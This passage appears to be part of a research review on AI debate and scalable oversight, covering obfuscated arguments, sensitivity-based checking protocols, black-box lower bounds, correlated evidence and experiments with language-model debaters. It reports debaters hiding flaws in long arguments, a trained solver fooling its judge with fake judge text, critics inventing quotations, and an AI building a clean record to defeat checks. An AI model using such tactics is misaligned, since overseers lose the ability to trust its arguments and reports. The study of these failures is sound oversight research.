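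The dishonest debater looks for a relevant claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say. The claim should probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and have about a 50% chance of being true anyway. After repeating this many times, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support the wrong answer. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they studied.

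Judges can't simply distrust arguments that look long or contrived, because honest arguments often look that way too. An honest debater may have solved the problem with a shortcut that the judge has no reason to trust, and then has to build a longer argument without it.

### What limited debaters can establish

Barnes and Christiano concluded that their earlier hope had been too optimistic. If the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may also use random numbers. In practice, the debaters must be able to verify the argument with their own computing power. Either the argument is short enough for them to find a single flaw, or it is robust enough that it fails only if it has many flaws, so random checks will find one. If the debaters can check every step, there is little need for an elaborate debate.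 Both sides can write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate a person can check them.

An argument may be far too long for a person to follow but short enough for the debaters, so debate can help with some judgments that people couldn't check alone. But following one path through an exponentially large tree can't justify trust in the whole tree. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no argument that is short or robust enough.

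Their explanation is that experts are often right to be 90% confident even when they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write an argument that justifies that confidence and that a layperson can check at every step. Experts reason with concepts that make an argument much shorter, and they may trust those concepts because of long experience. In a reply under the post, a commenter imagines a physicist who says that, after many such problems, one approach feels as if it will get messy and another feels cleaner. That feeling may be good evidence for the physicist, but the judge can't check it.

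This is the strongest case so far that some learned evaluations are infeasible to spell out, but the evidence behind it is limited. Barnes and Christiano present examples of argument trees but don't measure how often obfuscation wins or how much longer an explicit argument has to be. When a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the errors in the dishonest arguments, the answer was "not systematically". Barnes later raised other doubts in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*. She suggested that the honest debaters may have used poor tactics, since they could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also thought it plausible that the general recipe fails for many claims, because the debaters' knowledge has some structure that helps them find the flaw.

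### Typical cases and chosen ones

In most of the earlier cases, nobody was trying to make the judgment hard to spell out. Engineers designed the circuits in the hardware competition to do a job, and solving time grew exponentially for only about a fifth of them. But a debater who benefits from a hidden mistake has a reason to look for the hard cases, so that figure is less reassuring than it would be if AI systems picked their decompositions at random.

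Suppose only one in a million ways of splitting up a claim hides the mistake. An overseer who studies a thousand random ones has a 0.1% chance of seeing such a case and will probably conclude that the problem is negligible. A debater who can try a million random ones has a 63% chance of finding at least one. Training can carry out this search without anyone intending it, because it reinforces whatever wins debates. Average-case results depend on how the inputs are distributed, and here a debater who wants to win chooses that distribution.

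A worst-case bound is therefore more relevant to debate than to chess or chemistry, although it still exaggerates the danger if the opponent can't find the hard cases or the overseer can refuse them. Refusing them means losing some true arguments, however. The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), for example, can't tell true arguments from false ones if small errors in the subclaims could change the conclusion, so it has to exclude both.

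### Debates between language models

Human debaters produced the obfuscated arguments, and language models may be better or worse at making them. In a 2025 comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Geoffrey Irving wrote that later experiments on scalable oversight had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". Researchers published several larger or more realistic experiments in 2026, but most still had little chance of detecting it.

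*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test with human judges. Across five experiments, 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the statements, and the judges chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which could be the wrong one, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could also be chance.

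These debates helped human judges, but the judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time on questions with two possible answers. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, so a whole debate was at most 600 words. That is too short for an argument with dozens of levels and branches, so these debates can't show whether debaters would hide a mistake in one.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming problems and abstract puzzles, whose solutions a program can mark. A critic, played by the same model, then agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They compared this with judges that heard from the solver but not the critic. Adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no clear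 difference in the other two.

The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what it said. Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. So when debate worked, the critic could usually point to the problem straight away. An obfuscated argument is one where even a strong critic can't do this. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a longer account of the same project, adds mathematics problems and concludes that the judge also has to be above a certain level of ability.

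Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried to imitate the effects of training without the expense. It sampled 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and favoured the ones that did best with the judge. On 28 questions in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles, adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate. Choosing the most effective critiques instead of typical ones made no clear difference. Each question took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500. The number of calls grows exponentially with the number of turns, so deeper debates were too expensive. The group did not test debates that repeatedly split claims into simpler ones, where obfuscation would be most likely to appear, and left them for future work.

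### What training did to the debaters

The best evidence on training comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on competition-style mathematics, with a fixed, weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. After 30% of the training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that imitated a judge or critic. When they trained the model as both solver and critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the correct answers determined the reward.

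The critic also learned to mislead. When it could write as much as it liked, it won almost every debate by being long-winded, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. With a weaker judge, it routinely invented quotations from the solution. A more careful judge could have caught these by checking the solution. Obfuscated arguments are more worrying because a careful judge can check every quotation, and many of the steps, without finding anything wrong.

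One of their additional experiments comes closer to the claim about experts. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when the researchers rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. So a model may be able to tell that a solution is wrong without being able to persuade a weaker judge. The researchers suspect that the judge was resistant to persuasion or gave noisy feedback, so the result doesn't show that the critic's knowledge was impossible to explain.

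In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues try to make debaters cooperate. Two models look for the source of their disagreement and may change their minds. On difficult exam questions, weaker judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method, compared with 49.2% when the models had to defend their first answers. But the researchers assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they acknowledge that a dishonest model could undermine either method. The improvement is therefore little evidence of how well judges would do against an opponent who chooses the steps.

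In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to split claims repeatedly when debating questions about long texts. The models never learned to do this well, even without anyone trying to deceive them. Subclaims often drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support, and the model that estimated their probabilities often gave answers close to 50%. The trees were also shallow, and the researchers didn't test deliberately hidden flaws, so the question about obfuscation remains open.

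They suggest testing it with deep trees, hidden flaws and branches that take very different amounts of work to check. Barnes would also like better-trained judges who spend longer on each question, and would measure success more strictly, by whether the judge reaches the correct answer with very high reliability. Many experiments instead test whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin, which requires many judgments and so encourages short, shallow debates.

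## Reviews of evidence: cost set by sensitivity instead of size

Random checks quickly expose a false conclusion that rests on many false steps, but they are likely to miss the error when the conclusion rests on only one. Li and colleagues turned this observation into a formula for the work needed to check an argument, which depends mainly on the smallest number of errors that could overturn the conclusion and much less on the number of subclaims.

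### A review of 99 papers

In their example, an AI agent, Alice, claims that a statistical assumption in her social science project is justified. Everyone agrees to accept this if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must have misreported at least 17 of the 66, or about a quarter. A second AI system, Bob, would then have a 96% chance of finding a misreported paper by checking ten of the 66 at random. Bob can ignore the other 33, because any mistakes there would only strengthen the claim.

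Now suppose Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the claim. One misreported paper would be enough to make it false. Ten random checks would find that paper only 20% of the time, and Bob has to check all 50 to be sure. The two reviews are the same size and use the same rule, so Bob needs more checks here only because the margin is smaller.

### Measuring sensitivity

Li and colleagues measure this with the *fractional block sensitivity*, ρ. Call a set of subclaims *sensitive* if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. In the first review, any 17 of the 66 supporting papers form a sensitive set. Now give each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1. The smallest total weight that achieves this is ρ:

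ρ = min Σ tᵢ, where the sum of tᵢ over each sensitive set is at least 1

This is a linear program. Its dual, an equivalent problem, assigns weights to the sensitive sets and maximizes their total, while requiring that the weights of the sets containing any one subclaim add up to at most 1.

In the first review, the best weighting gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With the same two-thirds majority, ρ approaches 4 as the list grows. In the second review, each supporting paper is a sensitive set by itself and needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. If a conclusion needs all of its q subclaims to be true, ρ equals q.

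A fragile argument can still be easy to check. Suppose the rule gives one huge trial more weight than all the other papers combined. An error in that trial could overturn the conclusion, but Bob knows where to look, so ρ is 1. The value of ρ is high only when a decisive error could be in many different places.

An overseer can calculate ρ from Alice's answers and the agreed rule before anyone checks a paper. This is a big advantage over the circuit formulas, where finding the short summaries that explain a solver's speed is NP-hard. For complicated rules, the number of sensitive sets can grow exponentially with the number of subclaims, but for a majority vote, calculating ρ takes only a division.

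### The protocol step by step

The judge may not be able to assess a whole paper, so Alice may have to split the claim about it into smaller claims, and split those again. The rules fix the number of levels, d, and the highest sensitivity allowed, ρ. A debate then goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question.
2. She splits it into q subclaims and answers each one. If these answers, combined by the agreed rule, don't give her main answer, she loses.
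3. Bob solves the linear program. If the sensitivity is above ρ, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with a probability proportional to its weight. Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
5. After d levels, the human judge answers the subclaim that is left. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

Suppose Alice's main answer is wrong. Correcting all her wrong answers to the subclaims would reverse the conclusion, so those subclaims form a sensitive set. Their weights sum to at least 1, and all the weights sum to at most ρ, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. The same reasoning applies at each of the d levels, so Alice loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d. An honest Alice who has a suitable argument never loses, so a single loss shows that her answer is false. About ρ^d runs give a 63% chance of seeing a loss, and three times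 as many give a 95% chance.

With 99 subclaims at each of three levels, the full tree has 970,299 final claims. If ρ is 4, ρ^d is 64, and 192 runs expose a false answer 95% of the time. At ten minutes for each final claim, that takes the judge 32 hours. If ρ is 50, ρ^d is 125,000, and that many checks take about ten working years. Small changes in the margin make a large difference:

| Papers said to support the claim | Smallest number misreported if the claim is false | ρ | ρ^d for three levels |
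|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| 51 | 2 | 25.5 | 16,581 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 770 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 8 |

The number of runs still grows exponentially with depth, as it does with perfect alpha-beta pruning. But in the theory of debate, depth usually grows only logarithmically with the problem's size, n. If each tenfold increase in n adds one level, a full tree with 99 branches grows roughly like n², while 4^d grows like n^0.6.

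Real arguments also mix robust and delicate levels, and the sensitivities multiply. Suppose the review has a two-thirds majority, but a paper counts as correct only if 20 statements about its data and methods all hold. Then ρ is about 4 at the robust first level and 20 at the delicate second level, so a tree with 1,980 final claims takes about 80 runs.

Bob never has to know which subclaim is false. This is the main improvement on the original form of debate, where Bob had to find the flaw and obfuscated arguments made that infeasible. But Alice has to know the answer to every subclaim she might have to defend, and obfuscated arguments still take a lot of work to check. In the example with unseen coin flips, each claim depends on two others that must both be true, so ρ is 2. Because the tree has only two branches at each level, ρ^d is 1,024, the same as the number of statements.

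The proof assumes the judge is always right about the final claims. If the judge gets 1% of them wrong at random, an honest Alice loses about 1% of runs. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, a dishonest Alice might lose only about 2.5%. Telling the two apart with 95% reliability would then take roughly 800 runs. With a ρ of 50, it would take more than a billion. So delicate arguments need an almost perfect judge and many checks.

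### Why a better protocol wouldn't help much

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a *black box*, meaning that it can ask the judge questions but can't use knowledge of how the judge reaches an answer. This result applies to each argument separately, unlike a worst-case bound. Suppose the sensitivity is at least ρ at every point where the argument splits, and all the final claims are different. A checker that is right at least 90% of the time must then ask at least 0.8 × ρ^d questions. For three levels (d = 3), that is about 51 questions if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if ρ is 50.

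The proof constructs a case that the checker usually gets wrong. If the checker asks the judge only m questions, there is some sensitive set of final claims that it asks about with probability at most m/ρ^d. Suppose a second judge gives the opposite answers on exactly that set and the same answers everywhere else. This reverses the right verdict, but the checker usually gets the same answers as before and so usually gives the same verdict. The argument holds even if the checker can see the whole tree, has help from an honest Bob and can ask Alice unlimited questions.

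The exponential blowup is therefore real for sensitive arguments but mild for robust ones. However, the theorem is about one particular tree, and a different argument for the same conclusion may be much less sensitive. Repetition can also reduce the work, because if every final claim comes down to the same question, one answer settles them all.

A protocol can avoid the bound by using more information about the source of its answers. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) give an example in which a single AI system proves its result to a checker without an opponent. If the answers come from a low-degree polynomial, the checker needs to look up only one of them. A database can be put into this form, but nobody knows how to do the same for human judgment. Li and colleagues think it implausible, because it would require reading the code that a person's judgment runs on.

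Chen and colleagues also have a method for robust computations, whose result stays the same if a fraction ε of the answers change. The AI system commits to its answers in advance, and in the most efficient version the checker looks up about 1/ε of them. In the first review, any 16 of the 99 answers could change without affecting the result, so the checker would look up about six, ignoring constant factors. The method doesn't need a second AI system as capable as the first, but it requires a complete description of the computation at the start. It also treats all answers alike, so it can't use the fact that one huge trial decides the result.

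They argue that robustness is natural to ask for when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes. That seems right for a literature review, where a 50-to-49 split is poor evidence anyway. The argument is less convincing for a proof, which can be good even though a single wrong step would break it.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* presents an earlier protocol for the same class of arguments. Alice again splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob now estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. She gains points if Bob's estimates at one level are inconsistent with his estimate at the level above in the direction she predicted, and loses points if she gets the direction wrong.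 The stakes rise each round, so that exposing an inconsistency late makes up for everything Alice lost before. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces Bob's estimates.

Suppose one of Alice's 100 subclaims is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can deal with this obfuscated argument without finding the flaw by giving each subclaim a 99% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks, his estimate is probably off by only one percentage point, so she has almost nothing to gain.

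An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is *stable*. In the main theorem, this means that if every subclaim's probability changes by less than a small amount ε, the conclusion's probability must change by less than half of ε. (The paper also uses the letter ρ, but for this ratio of one half.) Beth Barnes, who ran the physics debates, points out in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that this condition is strong because it excludes any argument in which errors can add up, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct.

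When an argument isn't stable, a dishonest Alice still can't expect to profit from it, but an honest Alice may lose too. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety.

The protocol from Li and colleagues covers the same arguments as the older one, with stronger guarantees. The older protocol works on average over many questions, and Bob has to learn his winning strategy because it depends on how Alice plays. In the proof, the computation this strategy needs grows at least as fast as 4^q, where q is the number of subclaims. With 99 subclaims, that is about 4 × 10^59, so the older protocol only suits arguments that split into a few parts at a time. In the new protocol, Bob follows a fixed procedure, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for each question individually.

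### Evidence that only looks independent

Alice can make a delicate argument stable by supporting each judgment with several independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. John von Neumann used the same idea in 1956 to build reliable circuits from unreliable parts. If 25 independent pieces of evidence are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong about once in six million cases. The construction takes a new vote at every level, so the evidence required grows exponentially with depth. With five votes at each of three levels, every original judgment needs 5³ = 125 independent pieces of evidence.

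Independence between pieces of evidence then matters for safety as well as usefulness, because a vote among pieces that share an error can make a false conclusion look robust. The protocol can't check for shared errors, because asking the judge about one piece at a time doesn't show whether the pieces tend to fail together.

*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* (2026) calculates how bad this can get. If all 25 pieces rely on the same source, which is wrong 10% of the time, each piece looks exactly as reliable as before, but the majority is now wrong 10% of the time. Adding more evidence from that source doesn't help. Even if the errors have a correlation of just 0.01, no amount of evidence is worth more than about 100 independent pieces, when measured by how much the average varies. In the worst case, a rare blind spot makes slightly more than half of the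 pieces fail together. If each piece is wrong 10% of the time and the correlation is 0.01, the majority could then be wrong up to about 0.6% of the time, however many pieces there are.

The post's author doesn't work on debate and says no specialist had checked the argument, but the formulas behind it are standard. The author suggests estimating the correlation from past debates and refusing to rely on the vote when the worst case is too likely. An AI system could get around this by behaving well until it had a clean record. The UK government's AI Security Institute lists the problem as one it wants researchers to work on. It warns that an AI system could make people overconfident by supplying many pieces of evidence that seem independent but come from one source.

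Bob's random checks in the newer protocol don't depend on independence in this way. If all 66 supporting papers share a mistake, the first check exposes it as long as the judge can recognise it, but no number of checks will expose a mistake that the judge can't see in any single paper. The agreed rule can also be wrong from the start, for example if it counts ten papers based on one dataset as ten votes. Someone has to notice this before the debate begins, because a low ρ doesn't indicate the problem.

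### Trying it with language models

Guan and Hou trained small models to debate long texts using prover-estimator debate, and hardly any of the theory's assumptions held. Bob's estimates were supposed to become accurate, but in the smallest model his accuracy stayed at around 60% with no clear trend. Alice was supposed to learn to exploit his errors, but training barely changed her behaviour, and her average reward stayed negative or close to zero. Her subclaims were too incoherent for the question of stability to arise.

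The final judgments were also noisy. The researchers used larger language models in place of the human judge and took a majority vote over several checks of each final claim. As described above, repeated checks by the same model may share the same errors, which would make the vote less reliable.

Guan and Hou don't think their results refute the protocol. They blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn from them in practice, and say that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. But their largest model was small, and training it for 120 rounds took four days on their hardware. They list model size and computing power among the study's limitations. An experiment this small can't separate the effect of the mismatch from the effect of scale. It does show that incentives that are good in theory aren't enough to make a model learn the intended strategy.

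Barnes was impressed by the technical work but doubted the theory's importance from the start, writing in 2025 that it shouldn't be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought an overseer could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part was recognising the honest arguments among them. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples from her original post. Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, replied that most people hadn't realised the problem was only about losing true arguments, so the result should be significant news to them.

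The lower bound from 2026 mostly supports Barnes. In the RSA-2048 example, the dishonest debater claims, for each of several ranges, that the number has no factor in that range. The argument fails if any of these claims is false, so ρ equals the number of ranges. The protocol can reject this argument as too sensitive, but then it must also reject honest arguments of the same form. Barnes hopes for a protocol that could accept large, delicate arguments when the debaters would quickly know which part contained any flaw. The lower bound doesn't rule this out entirely, because such debaters would have information that the black-box model leaves out.

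Nobody has measured how many important questions have robust arguments. Pfau suggests testing this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters can see the textbook's proof and the judge can't, so they have to argue about which proof would be natural or clear. Pfau finds it unclear what independent evidence would look like for such questions. Systematic reviews are a more promising case, because reviewers routinely leave out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

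### How much the judge has to read

Another line of theory gives a much lower estimate of the judge's work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits a judge has to read to decide a debate. For any problem that debate can settle efficiently, that count grows only with the logarithm of the input's size, and the paper puts it at around 20 for an input of a million bits.

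Alice writes out every step of the computation that would check the debate, and Bob points to a step that is wrong. If there are s steps, the judge reads about log₂ s bits to find the step Bob chose and three more to check it. That makes about 23 bits for a million steps and 63 for 10^18, so the total depends somewhat on how hard the problem is but stays small.

This is consistent with the lower bound of ρ^d because the debaters here have unlimited computing power. Alice can write out a computation of any length, and Bob always knows where the error is. The delicate review needs 125,000 checks when nobody knows where the error is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge's share of the work stays this small when the debaters have limited computing power, or when the final questions call for human judgment. The judge's small amount of reading is therefore little reassurance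 to an overseer whose debaters can't find the flaw.

### What debaters can learn from verdicts

Most theory about debate also assumes that the debaters know how the judge decides. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who have to learn this from the verdicts and never see the true answers. They think AI systems' advantage over people probably lies mostly in learning. They argue that even a superhuman system is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of NP-hard problems. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to do so, it has probably learned something about the cases that nature produces.

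Competition can hinder this learning. In one artificial example, the debaters know the answers to all the questions except one. They make at most one mistake if they cooperate, but they can be wrong half the time if each tries to beat the other, because winning depends on guessing which argument the judge will accept.

Wrong verdicts can also do more damage in debate than wrong labels do in ordinary machine learning. Suppose debaters would make at most d mistakes before learning the right answers from a perfect judge (d is no longer the depth here). In ordinary learning, k wrong labels add roughly k mistakes, plus a smaller term. In debate, k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k, even if the debaters cooperate. If d is 10, 20 wrong verdicts could cause on the order of 200 wrong answers. Lechner and colleagues also give a method that limits the damage by keeping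 the expected number of mistakes below 16 × d × k, but debaters may still be wrong often even when the judge they learn from is wrong only occasionally.

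## Which oversight judgments stay infeasible to spell out

An overseer would like to know how long an explicit reconstruction will be before starting on it. Nobody has a general method for that, but the eight cases in which researchers measured or calculated the work give some guidance:

| Case | Growth in theory | Work in practice | What reduced it | What stayed hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | b^d lines, or about b^(d/2) with perfect pruning | 1.5 × 10^18 positions to solve Othello; chess unsolved | Good guesses about the best move; stored positions | Explaining an advantage that appears only after many turns |
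| Circuits and ciphers | 2^n settings of n variables | Linear growth for 333 of 766 circuits, exponential for 148; up to 3.4 × 10^38 keys for AES | Short summaries between the steps of a circuit | Ciphers; predicting which circuits are easy |
| Images and molecules | 2^n table entries | 2.8 million core hours for FeMo-co | Local interactions; decades of chemistry | Proving that no lower energy exists; naming the parts of an image classifier |
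| Small transformer | 64^K inputs | 34 million operations instead of 140 trillion, for a weaker guarantee | Knowing the network's mechanism | Small errors that may not cancel; a network with 432 weights |
| Mathematical proofs | Faster than any fixed number of exponentials, without lemmas | Roughly 4 to 50 times the length of the ordinary proof | Lemmas | Finding the lemmas; checking the definitions |
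| Expert ratings | 2^11 patterns of 11 cues | 12 numbers for 59% of the variation in a psychologist's ratings | Cues that mostly add up | Reading the cues; rare exceptions; answers trained against the list |
| Physics arguments | b^d claims | About 30 claims with less than half the tree expanded; nobody measured a full tree | Nothing reliable | Errors that neither debater can find |
| Reviews of evidence | ρ^d checks | 192 checks for 970,299 final claims, by calculation | A wide margin | Narrow margins; errors that many sources share |

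### What separates the cases

The theoretical growth is hopeless in every row, so it can't tell an overseer which judgments to give up on. Size doesn't help much either, since solvers handle circuit formulas with millions of variables and fail on a cipher key of 128 bits. Five questions do better:

- Does the verdict have a certificate? The red-and-blue colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 is one, but nobody knows a short proof that 7,825 is impossible.
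- Can the steps share results? Lemmas kept the Fermat proof to a manageable length, but a failed guess at an AES key reveals almost nothing about the next guess.
- How many errors would overturn the verdict? A review with 66 supporting papers out of 99 has room for mistakes, and one with 50 has none.
- Who picks the case? Engineers design circuits to do a job, while cipher designers and dishonest debaters look for hard cases on purpose.
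- Does the knowledge come from reasoning or from a mass of examples? Ramanujan's answer to the street puzzle follows from a few lines of algebra. A doctor who recognises a feature in a biopsy learned it from many earlier slides, and there may be no short argument for it.

A certificate makes the other four questions almost irrelevant. If an AI system produces the factors of a number, it doesn't matter how the system found them or whether it is aligned.

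Knowledge from examples poses a different problem from exponential growth. Going back through all the examples takes work proportional to their number, which may still be in the billions.

### Code with a flaw and code without one

A program can search a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle entry of the part that remains. Many programs used to find the middle by adding the positions of the two ends and halving the sum. Java stores such positions as whole numbers up to 2,147,483,647, and larger sums wrap round to negative numbers. If the ends are at positions 1.2 billion and 1.8 billion, the sum becomes −1,294,967,296, so the program looks for an entry at a negative position and crashes. Java's standard library had this flaw for about nine years before anyone publicised it, in 2006.

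Those two positions certify that the code has a flaw, because anyone can run the program on them and watch it fail. No single pair can certify that the code is free of this flaw. Testing all of the roughly 2.3 × 10^18 possible pairs at a billion a second would take 73 years, but a proof can cover them all. The corrected program adds half the distance between the two positions to the lower one, so the result can't go beyond the upper one.

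About half of all pairs of positions trigger the flaw, so a tester who picked positions at random would have found it almost immediately. It went unnoticed because real lists were much too short to trigger it, but an attacker isn't limited to such lists.

The best-known figures for a whole program come from seL4, the core of an operating system. Gerwin Klein and colleagues published its verification in 2009. The proof had about 200,000 lines for about 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code, and the project took roughly 20 work-years. One program doesn't show how proofs grow with the length of the code, but 23 is about the ratio mathematicians get when they formalize an ordinary proof.

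By 2026, AI provers had made these lines cheap. At the speed and price of the first Fermat run, 200,000 lines would take about four hours and cost around $4,600. Software would probably take longer and cost more, because the Fermat agents could follow a published literature, which a new program doesn't have. Even at a hundred times the price, the 200,000 lines would cost far less than 20 years of expert work.

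People still have to read the specification, which states what the program should do. seL4's specification took about 4,900 lines, more than half the length of its code. The proof also assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly, and it didn't rule out leaks of secret information through how long operations take. So an overseer can get a proof that code lacks certain kinds of flaw, but not one that rules out every flaw someone might later care about.

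The overseer can also refuse any program that arrives without a proof. A system would then gain nothing by hiding a flaw in tangled code, and an honest system could write its code so that the proof is easy. Code review for flaws that people can define is therefore feasible to spell out, even though it looks infeasible.

### Translating a language that only the model knows

The computer scientist Wei Dai used translation as a test case for factored cognition in an online exchange with Christiano, partly in reply to Christiano's *Universality and security amplification*. Dai asked how a tree of workers, all expert translators but each seeing only a small piece, could match the best machine translator. The only way he could think of was for each worker to act as one artificial neuron and do arithmetic, ignoring everything they knew about the two languages.

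Christiano thought the workers could instead work out the meaning of the text first, then express it in the other language. To find the meaning of a phrase, they would ask whether it was an idiom, what its parts meant, and how it was used in a database of sentences. He had often played a game in which someone named a task that seemed impossible to split up and he had to split it. He found it very hard to get stuck.

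Dai asked to see this done for an ambiguous 20-word sentence about schoolchildren who couldn't sit still. Christiano's sketch split the sentence in two at every possible place, listed the plausible meanings of each part, and judged how well each pair fit together. It reached one meaning of the sentence quickly, but the other would have needed a much deeper tree or a very large database search. Christiano said that working through the whole tree was exponentially slow.

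Memoization, which here means storing the possible meanings of each phrase, would remove most of that growth. There are about 1.77 billion ways to keep dividing a 20-word sentence until only single words are left, but they contain only 210 different phrases, so workers who stored those meanings would have to consider just 1,330 divisions. The hard part is deciding which meanings are plausible, and Dai's main objection applies to that step. Translators can use their knowledge of what is plausible only when they see a whole sentence in context. They can't write it down, and a worker who sees three words can't use it.

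Christiano accepted that splitting the work into small tasks would lose some of the workers' abilities, and hoped that the tree could make up for this by learning from outside sources. Dai replied that the tree might have to reinvent linguistics, including concepts that linguists haven't discovered yet, and that a network may find this harder to learn than translation itself. When a customer returns a bad translation, ordinary training adjusts all the weights that contributed to it, but nobody knew how to find the part of an enormous tree that was responsible for a mistake. Christiano answered that the tree should use whatever mechanism the network uses. Sometimes that would be a rule that works well but has no detectable internal structure, and overseers would then need a separate argument that the rule was safe.

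About two years later, Christiano described a harder version in *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem* (2020). A model learns English and Klingon from separate collections of text, and no person knows both languages. Two debaters disagree about whether "qapla" means a great success or a minor one. They can quote passages that use the word, but each is only weak evidence, and to interpret it they have to agree on what the other words mean. The model may not even remember the passages, just as a Spanish speaker can't list the conversations that taught them a word. Christiano wrote that no existing method could handle this as models grew more capable, which is close to what Dai had argued.

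Suppose, using invented numbers, that each passage in the debate favours the right meaning 51% of the time, independently of the others. The judge then needs about 6,800 passages for the majority to be right 95% of the time. A 51-to-49 vote also has a sensitivity of about 50, so each further level of argument about the other words in a passage could multiply the number of random checks by 50.

The judge could instead repeat the model's learning, but reading a billion words of Klingon once, at 250 words a minute, would take a person 33 working years. Splitting up the learning has a related problem, which Christiano described in the comments on *My research methodology* (2021). It produces intermediate results, such as statistics for each half of the data, that are too large for the model to memorise and take too much computation to reproduce later.

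Christiano's own proposal, which he called a "vague hope", is to test explanations by whether they help someone predict text. A helper model generates explanations of Klingon phrases, and a person uses them to guess the next word in a text. Training rewards the helper when the guesses are good. The person then uses the same helper to judge translations. A reader pointed out in the comments that misleading explanations could also earn the reward. If the next word is Klingon for "pineapple", the helper could explain the text as being about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza, whatever the text actually means. The proposal therefore depends on preferring natural explanations to contrived ones. Christiano had no reliable way to do that in general, though he thought a crude preference might be good enough for translation.

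This judgment is plausibly infeasible to spell out, mainly because it summarises more text than anyone can go through. An explanation that keeps helping people predict new Klingon text is still decent evidence that the model understands the language, but it is weaker evidence that the model reports the meaning honestly when nobody is testing it on the next word.

### The promise of a research direction

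Researchers often can't say why one experiment looks more promising than another. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models choose experiments, without asking them to explain their choices. The benchmark has eight research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test describes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. The model can use up to 40 hours on one high-end GPU. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt at each task set the standard.

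Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The estimate is very uncertain (95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37), mostly because results varied widely between tasks. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

An overseer who has such scores doesn't need the reasons. But the scores exist because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick and reliable feedback. Scoring a result typically takes under ten minutes. On four tasks, they hid the scoring method from two older models, which had to guess what counted as progress. The models' efficiency fell to 49% and 40% of its earlier level, but with only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant.

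Some of what people call taste is easy to write down. The best human experts first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The experts' rule fits in one sentence, and an overseer could check whether a model follows it.

Predictions are another partial check. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models' errors were about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows. A model that predicts experiments well probably has useful knowledge about them, whether or not it can explain that knowledge.

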